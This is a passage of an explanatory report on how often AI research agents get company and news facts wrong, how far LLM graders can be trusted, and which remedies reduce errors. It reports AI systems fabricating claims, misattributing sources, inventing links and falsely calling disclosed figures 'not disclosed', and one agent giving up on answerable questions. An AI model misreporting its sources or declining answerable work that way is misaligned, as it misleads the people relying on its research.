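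A type of error can make up a similar share of all errors in two groups of answers but occur much more often in one group. Source divergence, in which a chatbot relies on a page with different details, made up 39.5% of the errors on questions from the BBC's French-language African service and 38.5% of those on Hindi questions. But the chatbots got about 10% of the French questions and 20.7% of the Hindi ones wrong, so source divergence affected about 4% of the French answers and 8% of the Hindi ones.

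This conversion works for the news test because each wrong answer has exactly one label. It can't be applied to AlphaEval, where Lu and colleagues classify about 30% of retrieval failures as factual hallucination but do not say how many failures they found or how many reports contained them. These hallucinations could therefore appear in a few reports or in nearly all of them.

Error rates for single claims also can't be applied directly to whole answers. Xu and colleagues found that the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews did not support 11.0% of the claims. An average overview contained about 13 claims, so about 1.4 of them were unsupported. If the unsupported claims were spread at random, about 78% of overviews would contain at least one, but the share would be much lower if they were concentrated in a few overviews.

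If each figure in a company report has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a report with 20 figures has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one error.

### The main rates compared

*Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on long web research tasks, such as finding several pieces of furniture that meet a list of conditions. The table compares its failure rates with the main failure rates from other tests.

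| Test | Task | Models | Date | Unit counted | Grader | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | News questions with five options | 6 chatbots, including GPT-5 | February 2026 | Answers | Program | 11.9% wrong |
| Suzgun and colleagues | News questions without options | The same 6 | April 2026 | Answers | 3 LLM judges | About 29% wrong |
| LiveSearch | Current market figures | 6 models, including GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Answers | Comparison with a financial data service | 23%–29% wrong |
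| FinFIRST | Finance research | 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | Tasks | LLM judge | 28%–63% not completed |
| *Mind2Web 2* | Long web research tasks | 10 systems, including OpenAI's deep research | Mid-2025 | Tasks | Judge programs that use an LLM | 72%–94% not completed |
| LongSearchEval | Web research | 16 models | 2026 | Answers | LLM judge | 44% incorrect or poorly supported |
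| Xu and colleagues | Popular searches | Google's AI Overviews | March–April 2026 | Claims | LLM judge | 11% unsupported |
| Haque and colleagues | Investment reports | 4 deep research systems from 2025 | 2026 | Claims | LLM judges | 14%–59% without confirmed support |
| Zhan and colleagues | Research tasks chosen to provoke errors | 6 deep research systems | 2026 | Claims | Automated check | 22%–32% fabricated or misattributed |
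| Rao and colleagues | General research questions | 10 models and deep research systems | 2026 | Web addresses | Program | 3%–13% apparently invented |

Question format alone can make a large difference. In the news test, removing the answer options lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 22 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 11, so a multiple-choice test also makes weak models look closer to strong ones.

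The rates for claims measure whether the linked source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. An answer that gives the correct number of Amazon shares but the wrong link fails the test by Haque and colleagues, but it would pass in LiveSearch, which grades only the number.

LiveSearch and FinFIRST are the most relevant studies for someone who wants a single company or market figure. The models in LiveSearch got 23% to 29% of the figures wrong, and the two best models in FinFIRST gave wrong final answers on 22% and 23% of the tasks. About one wrong answer in four is a reasonable estimate for strong models of September 2026 on moderately difficult questions. That rate is probably too high for a large company's latest annual revenue, because LiveSearch left out question types that earlier models had all answered correctly, and most FinFIRST tasks require a calculation.

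### How far can the graders be trusted?

Language models graded most of these tests, so grading mistakes also affect the rates. Eight finance experts graded a sample of 50 answers to check GLM-5.1, the judge in FinFIRST. Its agreement with them was 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In AlphaEval, the LLM judge agreed with the stricter of two experts on 85.0% of 1,000 points and with the more lenient one on 89.7%. Chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement with the stricter expert. Kappa, the share of the gap between chance and perfect agreement that the judge covered, was 0.70 for the stricter expert and 0.78 for the more lenient one. The two experts agreed with each other slightly less often than the judge agreed with either, so the judge was about as consistent as a third expert, though it tended to be lenient.

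These judges had a fairly easy job, because experts had already written down what a good answer should contain. Noticing an unknown error in a long report is much harder. *Time to REFLECT* tested this by planting one error in each of 472 agent reports or records of the agents' work. A judge scored the original and altered versions separately, and passed if it scored the original higher. The best judges passed on 45.7% of reasoning errors, 54.5% of tool-use errors and 47.5% of errors in final reports.

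These results show that an overall score may not reflect a serious error, so a market report that an LLM judge rates 4 out of 5 may still contain a false market share. The results do not mean that the judges did worse than a coin toss, because a tie counted as a miss. A judge that overlooked the error and gave both versions the same score therefore failed.

Judges did better when they graded one passage at a time. On final reports, GPT-5.4 improved from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.5% to 56.9%. Part of the gain comes from showing the judge the altered passage directly. The result is still a reason to prefer tests such as FinFIRST, which check one requirement at a time, over tests in which the judge gives a single overall score.

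Newer judges have a similar weakness, in that they can agree with people about which report is better and still miss many specific changes. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator on GPT-5.5 that compares two research reports in detail and checks important claims on the web. It matched human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs. On 119 pairs in which the researchers had deliberately changed a report's quality, it scored 64.2% on macro-F1, which weights each possible verdict equally.

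Human experts also make mistakes. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists with PhD-level training checked claims in research reports on their own subjects. The researchers had mixed in claims with known answers, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of those hidden claims correctly. About four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so a specialist who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%. The specialists' main fault was therefore accepting plausible false claims. The 60.8% is not an estimate of how many labels are correct in an ordinary test, where false claims are less common.

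The specialists improved when they reviewed an AI agent's verdicts and evidence. After one round, they judged 80.4% of the hidden claims correctly, compared with about 73% for the agent alone. After two more rounds with stronger agents, they reached 90.9%. They could often recognize good evidence that they had failed to find themselves. In the first round, the agent misled them on only 2.8% of the hidden claims, while they rejected its mistaken verdict on 13.3%.

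Huang and colleagues used the revised labels to test automated fact-checkers. Their checker, running on GPT-4.1, was right on 83.4% of the claims, compared with 69.1% for the best alternative. With GPT-5, it reached 87.2%. But the specialists had accepted some revisions generated by this checker, so the labels may favor it. It also cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or $232 for a report with 200 claims.

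Wrong or ambiguous labels can make a good system look worse than it is. On SciFact, an older test of scientific claims, the checker's accuracy rose from 84.6% to an estimated 94.7% after researchers reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the label. This method can only raise the score, because nobody reviews the cases where the checker and the label are wrong in the same way.

The same limit applies to the judge programs in Mind2Web 2. A person checked 720 of their decisions and disagreed with 35. A developer reviewed those 35 and concluded that the person was wrong in 27. Gou and colleagues attribute seven of the disagreements to errors by the judge programs and so report an accuracy of 99.03%. But an average task needs 34 such decisions. If errors occurred at random, about 28% of the graded answers would contain at least one wrong decision, though not every wrong decision would change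 the task's result.

A judge model may also grade related models too leniently. In FinFIRST, GLM-5.1 graded three other GLM models. The agreement figure covers all the sampled answers, so it can't show whether GLM-5.1 graded those three more leniently than the rest.

### How do agents compare with people?

The published results of FinFIRST and the news test include no human scores, so they can't show whether an agent that gets a quarter of its figures wrong is still more accurate than the person it replaces. Wang and colleagues had a second expert solve every finance task from scratch, but they used the results to correct the tasks rather than to measure the experts' accuracy.

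Mind2Web 2 does include a human comparison. Seven people attempted 30 of the tasks, with three assigned to each. They completed 54% of their attempts in full, compared with 28% for OpenAI's deep research system, the best of the ten systems. With partial credit, people scored 79% and the system 54%. People took 18 minutes on average, and the system took 8.

The comparison is rough because the systems faced 120 tasks and the seven people only 30 of them. The participants also had much less at stake than an analyst preparing a report for a client. Their most common error was breaking a condition of the task. For example, one person listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as an American institution. The best deep research systems made this kind of mistake less often.

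On questions whose answers change over time, such as current prices, most of the systems did worse than on the other questions, while people did about as well or better. Gou and colleagues attribute this to live websites, which people can browse but many of the systems could not. Company research involves many such changing facts, so people's advantage there in mid-2025 may have been larger than their average advantage in this test.

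For 83% of the tasks, at least one of the three people succeeded in full, but only about half of all attempts were fully successful. One person's answer is therefore also a weak standard for judging an agent.

Later comparisons of agents with people cover other kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, in which human graders compare an agent's work with a paid professional's. The index's projects include architecture, animation and data analysis, and an agent could improve greatly at these without getting better at finding the right funding round for a company.

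### Old rates and new models

Failure rates are still cited long after the models behind them have been replaced. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism reported that eight AI search tools had answered more than 60% of its queries incorrectly when asked to identify a news article's headline, publisher, date and web address from an excerpt. Suzgun and colleagues still cited the study in 2026. Because it tested attribution in early 2025, it is weak evidence of how often a current agent gets a company's revenue wrong.

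Most of the models in the table also have successors. The systems in Mind2Web 2 date from mid-2025, and the news test used GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Even FinFIRST's leaders from September 2026 are no longer the newest. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol on an index that combines many tests.

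A model can improve at general tasks and still get company facts wrong. In a test of computer tasks reported by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in LiveSearch, GPT-6 Astra got about a quarter of the market figures wrong.

There is better evidence that newer models invent fewer answers. Signal65, a commercial testing firm, gave models documents and asked questions that the documents could not answer. GPT-5.6 Sol invented an answer to 10.3% of these questions, Claude Opus 5 to 7.6%, and Claude Fable 5.1 to only 0.7%. The test did not cover the web, where a model that rarely invents answers could still take a company's current valuation from an old article.

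The research group Epoch AI has tested newer models on its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index.

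These scores can't be converted into rates of factual error, because a model can fail an employer's standard by relying on its first attempt or missing the most important finding, even if every figure in its report is correct. But the 17-point gap between two models with similar index scores suggests that a firm can't infer the quality of an agent's research from its general ranking.

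## What reduces these errors?

Without waiting for better models, a firm can change which data an agent can reach, check claims before they enter the report and change how people review the result. Each remedy works on different errors. A financial database, for example, can help an agent find the right figure, but it won't repair a broken link. Researchers have rarely run the same agent with and without a remedy, so the effect of some common advice is unknown.

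### Financial databases instead of web pages

An agent should retrieve fewer imprecise figures if it can query a database for one company, metric and period. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tested this with 500 questions, each answered by a single number, such as a company's inventories at the end of 2020. Agents answered first with web search alone and then with added tools that look up a company, list its metrics and return the values. The table gives the results with extended reasoning turned on.

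| Model | Web search only | With the database | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% | 18.4 |

Claude's gain is unusually large because its web search returned only snippets, while the other two agents could open pages and read PDF files. Claude also gave up on 55% of the questions when it had only web search. In one case, a snippet contained the quarterly revenue it needed, but Claude replied that it could not verify the figure. For agents that can open pages, a gain of about 20 points is a better estimate.

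Even 20 points may be too optimistic. Both researchers work for Daloopa, which sells the database, and they took every question from it, so it always held the answer. The database covers more than 4,000 public companies but would help little with a private startup such as Harvey.

The paper reports response times but not the price of the data. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy with the database from 80.2% to 89.2% and its median response time from 9.9 to 31.2 seconds. Claude Opus gained 2.8 percentage points in accuracy and took about four seconds longer.

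### The wrong year from the right database

Kim and Huang examined the 46 errors that Claude Opus still made with the database and extended reasoning. In 29 of them (63%), or about 6% of all its answers, it used the wrong period. In another nine, it chose a similar metric, such as gross production instead of net.

Many of the period errors come from fiscal years, the 12-month periods that companies use for their accounts. One question was about a company's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in March 2023. Some sources name a fiscal year after the calendar year it ends in, but Daloopa names it after the year it starts in.

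| Label | Period if named after the starting year | Period if named after the ending year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 April 2022 to 31 March 2023 | 1 April 2021 to 31 March 2022 |
| 2023 | 1 April 2023 to 31 March 2024 | 1 April 2022 to 31 March 2023 |

The agent requested 2023 and so received the figure for the year after the one in the question. This is the reverse of stale-data substitution, because the figure was too new. For companies whose fiscal year ends in December, both conventions give the same label, and Claude was right about 96% of the time. For non-American companies whose year ends in March, it was right on only 11 of 17 questions.

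Forecasts can also cause confusion because the period in which a company announces one may differ from the period it covers. On 11 March 2021, the software company Domo forecast revenue of at least 56.5 million dollars for the first quarter of its fiscal 2022. Daloopa files a forecast under the period in which the company announced it, but the agent searched under the quarter it covered and found a figure of 60 million dollars from a later announcement.

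Kim and Huang expect that explaining these conventions in the tools' descriptions would prevent most of the remaining errors, but they did not test this. People also get fiscal quarters wrong. The paper gives January to March 2015 as the last quarter of Smith & Wesson's fiscal 2015, but that fiscal year ended in April, so its last quarter ran from February to April.

### Supplying the right documents

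A firm can also avoid bad search results by giving the agent the documents directly. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), Luo, Gong and colleagues gave four agents the official filings and earnings releases of 30 companies and did not let them search the web. The agents wrote 1,440 investment memos, and an automatic checker compared 77,272 claims from the memos with the same documents.

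The documents contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the agent. But a memo contained about 50 to 60 claims, and 37% to 41% of the memos had at least one contradicted claim. Codex, running GPT-5.5, had the highest error rate per claim but the lowest share of affected memos, because its errors were concentrated, with six or more in 25 of its 360 memos. If they had been spread at random, about 68% of its memos would have contained one, rather than 37%.

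Most errors were wrong numbers, but about a third of Codex's (132 of 402) were false statements that a company had not disclosed a figure. In a memo on Home Depot, Codex wrote in three sections that growth in comparable sales was "not disclosed", although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%.

Human reviewers confirmed 188 of the 200 contradictions they examined. It is unclear how many errors the checker missed, because the paper still has placeholders for those results. The test also had no version with web search, so it shows which errors remain when the right documents are supplied, but not how many errors this prevents. Restricting the memos to the supplied documents also reduced their coverage, since they could not use news, market prices or analysts' reports.

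### Date-aware search

The obvious remedy for outdated facts is to rank newer pages higher. Ranking documents by both relevance and date helped a little in tests by Ahmed and colleagues.

Hu, Singh and colleagues had less success in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026). They gave three models 144 questions about changing facts, along with the right documents and others that were outdated or answered a slightly different question, for example about the United States instead of the world. The researchers compared direct answers with three methods: ranking documents by relevance and date, having a model filter out unsuitable documents, and extracting each possible answer with its date and source for comparison.

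| Method | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| Ranking by relevance and date | 54.9% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Filtering | 52.8% | 58.3% | 55.9% |
| Extracting and comparing | 56.9% | 60.4% | 44.1% |
| Right documents only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |

No method helped all three models, and differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance. Filtering had a much larger effect when the researchers added deliberately false pages with suspicious web addresses, and whether it helped depended on which model did the filtering. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen's from 43.1% to 59.0%, but lowered GLM's from 34.8% to 19.8%.

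Dates can also be misleading. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. A search result may show a page's original publication date even if the text has changed since. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) therefore has a language model use each result's text to judge how recent it is.

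An agent may also read an old copy of the right page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI search services on public web pages, using both the normal address and a version that forced a fresh download. Anthropic's service gave outdated answers for 20 pages at the normal address and three wrong answers with the forced version. For OpenAI, Google and xAI, the differences were small enough to be chance. Only Anthropic's service reported when it had fetched a page.

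### Asking directly whether something has changed

Agents are much better at finding a change when the question mentions it. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) used pairs of questions about people who had recently died or left office. For example, Anne Hidalgo stopped being mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026. One question asked whether she was still mayor, and the other asked who could sign a pledge on behalf of a major European capital.

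When models used the companies' own search tools and high reasoning effort, their accuracy on the indirect questions was typically 15 points lower for people who had left office and 27.5 points lower for people who had died. An agent listing chief executives to contact could make the same mistake, so it is worth asking separately whether each person still holds the post.

Higher reasoning effort also raised accuracy on the indirect questions, by a median of 9 points for people who had left office and 31.5 points for people who had died. Nearly all of this gain came from searches that the models had skipped at low effort. However, Kimi K2.6 did no better on the indirect questions about deaths at high effort than at low. The extra searches also take time and money. GPT-5.4 ran a median of 16 queries per indirect question about deaths.

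### Checks before a claim enters the report

DealsFlow, a tool for screening startups seeking investment, adds checks against unsupported and exaggerated claims. Tang, Carson and colleagues (2026) describe in *DealsFlow* how Sapphire Capital Partners, a British fund manager, uses it. The tool reads the startup's pitch, consults the official company register and runs up to ten web searches from fixed templates. A language model then scores the startup in six categories, such as its founders and its market, and cites numbered sources.

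Two checks can lower these scores. In four factual categories, the program caps the score if nothing outside the pitch supports it. For example, if an early-stage startup scores 90 for customer demand based only on its pitch, the program cuts the score to 78. A second call to the same model, the "sceptic", then looks for contradictions and can subtract up to 20 points from a category but cannot add any.

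Two reviewers compared 240 cited claims from 20 reports with their sources. The sources fully supported 202 claims (84.2%), partly supported 22 and did not support 10. The reviewers could not open the sources for the other six. Fourteen of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. Of the 29 corrections, 12 toned down overstated claims, 8 removed or replaced unsupported ones, 6 added important missing issues and 3 repaired citations.

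The researchers also ran controlled comparisons on 142 investments that were at least three years old. They measured how well the scores matched the order of the investments' later returns. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Version | Correlation with later returns |
|---|---|
| Neither check | 0.381 |
| Cap only | 0.384 |
| Sceptic only | 0.435 |
| Both checks | 0.451 |

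The sceptic accounts for most of the improvement. But the comparison can't show whether the rule against raising scores matters, because an ordinary second review might have helped as much. The correlations may also be too high, since the web searches could return pages written after an investment had succeeded or failed.

The researchers also compared only the scores, not the number of false claims in reports written with and without the checks, so there is no evidence that the checks produced the 84.2%.

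Analysts spent 18.9 minutes on each application with DealsFlow and 44.7 without it. They spent half of the 18.9 minutes verifying sources and correcting errors. The time saving is a rough estimate, because a different analyst handled each version of an application and both analysts work with the fund manager. The cap can also lower the score of a sound company that has attracted little public attention.

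### Separate fact-checking agents

A second agent can check the first agent's finished work for fabricated or false claims. The checker that Huang and colleagues built for DeepFact was 83.4% accurate and cost $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

The researchers call the loss of accuracy from checking claims in groups minor, but it falls mainly on unsupported claims, which matter most. Their published figures imply that the checker wrongly accepted about a quarter of the unsupported claims when it checked claims one at a time and about two in five when it checked them in groups of ten. The claims came from scientific reports, so the rates for company research could differ.

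Checkers can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agents they check. Wu and colleagues tested their research-report evaluator with and without web checks, and it agreed with human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs either way. In some cases, the checks mixed up publication years or penalized a report because a source would not open. Simpler tools are more reliable at narrower jobs. The web-address checker built by Rao and colleagues removed nearly all broken links, but it can't check whether a page supports a claim.

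### Instructions to give dates and flag doubts

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to date every figure and mark the ones it could not confirm. No one seems to have measured how this instruction affects company research, and the evidence on similar instructions is mixed. Hirsch and colleagues found that an instruction to leave out uncited information, given to the agent that assembles AI-Q's reports, raised the share of supported claims by about 5 percentage points.

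Models still made many errors when given other instructions. In one set-up, Phukan and colleagues told models the date and their knowledge cutoff, and instructed them to search before answering questions that might depend on recent events. At low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 still ran no search on 68% of the indirect questions about deaths. In LiveSearch, Wang and colleagues gave agents similar instructions, but the agents got about a quarter of the figures wrong. Neither test included a version without the instructions, so the instructions may have prevented some errors. Phukan and colleagues also suggest telling agents to verify the facts behind an answer, but they haven't tested this.

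An agent can be wrong when it flags a figure as undisclosed, and Codex made this error 132 times. Luo and colleagues had told all four agents not to include unsupported figures, which may have encouraged the error. But two of the other agents never made it and the third made it only twice, so the instruction can't fully explain Codex's result.

### Asking for a revision

Asking an agent to fix a gap in its report can make the report worse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, asked five deep research systems to revise their reports. The systems made about nine in ten of the requested changes. But when asked to add or correct a single point, they dropped or weakened an average of 31% of the required points they had already covered. When asked to change only the format, they dropped or weakened 21%.

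Citations also got worse. The researchers tried two fixes, a step-by-step edit plan and a separate model to make the changes. These are the results for OpenAI's system when it had to add or correct one point.

| Version of the report | Cited claims supported by their sources | Covered points lost or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| First report | 74.6% | – |
| Ordinary revision | 52.4% | 29.6% |
| Revision from an edit plan | 48.3% | 16.1% |
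| Revision by a separate model | 44.2% | 10.7% |

Both fixes preserved the content but not the citations. The edit plan worked better for another system, DR Tulu, whose share of supported claims rose by 1.3 points instead of falling by 4.1. A general request to reflect on the report and revise it gave the worst results. After that request, Perplexity's system returned a report with no citations 68% of the time. The systems date from 2025 and some used small models, so newer ones may revise more reliably.

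### How to check a report

The DealsFlow analysts spent about seven minutes verifying the sources of each report, which had 12 cited claims on average. If they checked every claim, each one took about 35 seconds. At that rate, a report with 40 figures would take about 23 minutes to check. The steps below start with the figures that matter most.

1. **List every figure that the decision depends on, and check them all.** A low error rate is little protection. In the test by Luo and colleagues, fewer than 2% of claims contradicted the filings, but about four in ten memos contained such a claim.
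2. **Write down the company, metric, region and currency for each figure, and the first and last day of its period.** The wrong period caused 63% of the errors that Claude Opus still made with a financial database.
3. **Open the cited page and find the figure on it.** Haque and colleagues found a report that gave the wrong date for the end of the investigation into Amazon, although it linked to the regulator's own page. The agent may also have read an older copy of the page.
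4. **Search for a newer figure.** Ask directly whether the company has raised money since the date of the article, or whether the chief executive still holds the post. Agents in BlindToChange found far more changes when the question mentioned them.
5. **Trace the figure to the original filing or announcement, and check its definition.** Some agents in LiveSearch got a Chinese bond yield wrong because they relied on a secondary site.
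6. **Redo the sums, percentages and growth rates.** Wrong growth calculations made up 6% to 25% of the errors that Luo and colleagues found, depending on the agent.
7. **Look for what is missing.** Search for lawsuits, insolvency and failed fundraising, and check any statement that a figure is not available. The 20 DealsFlow reports missed nine important issues.
8. **Correct the report by hand if possible.** Otherwise, send all the corrections in one request, because the systems tested by Chen and colleagues did less damage when they had several points to fix at once. Then check the citations in the new version again.
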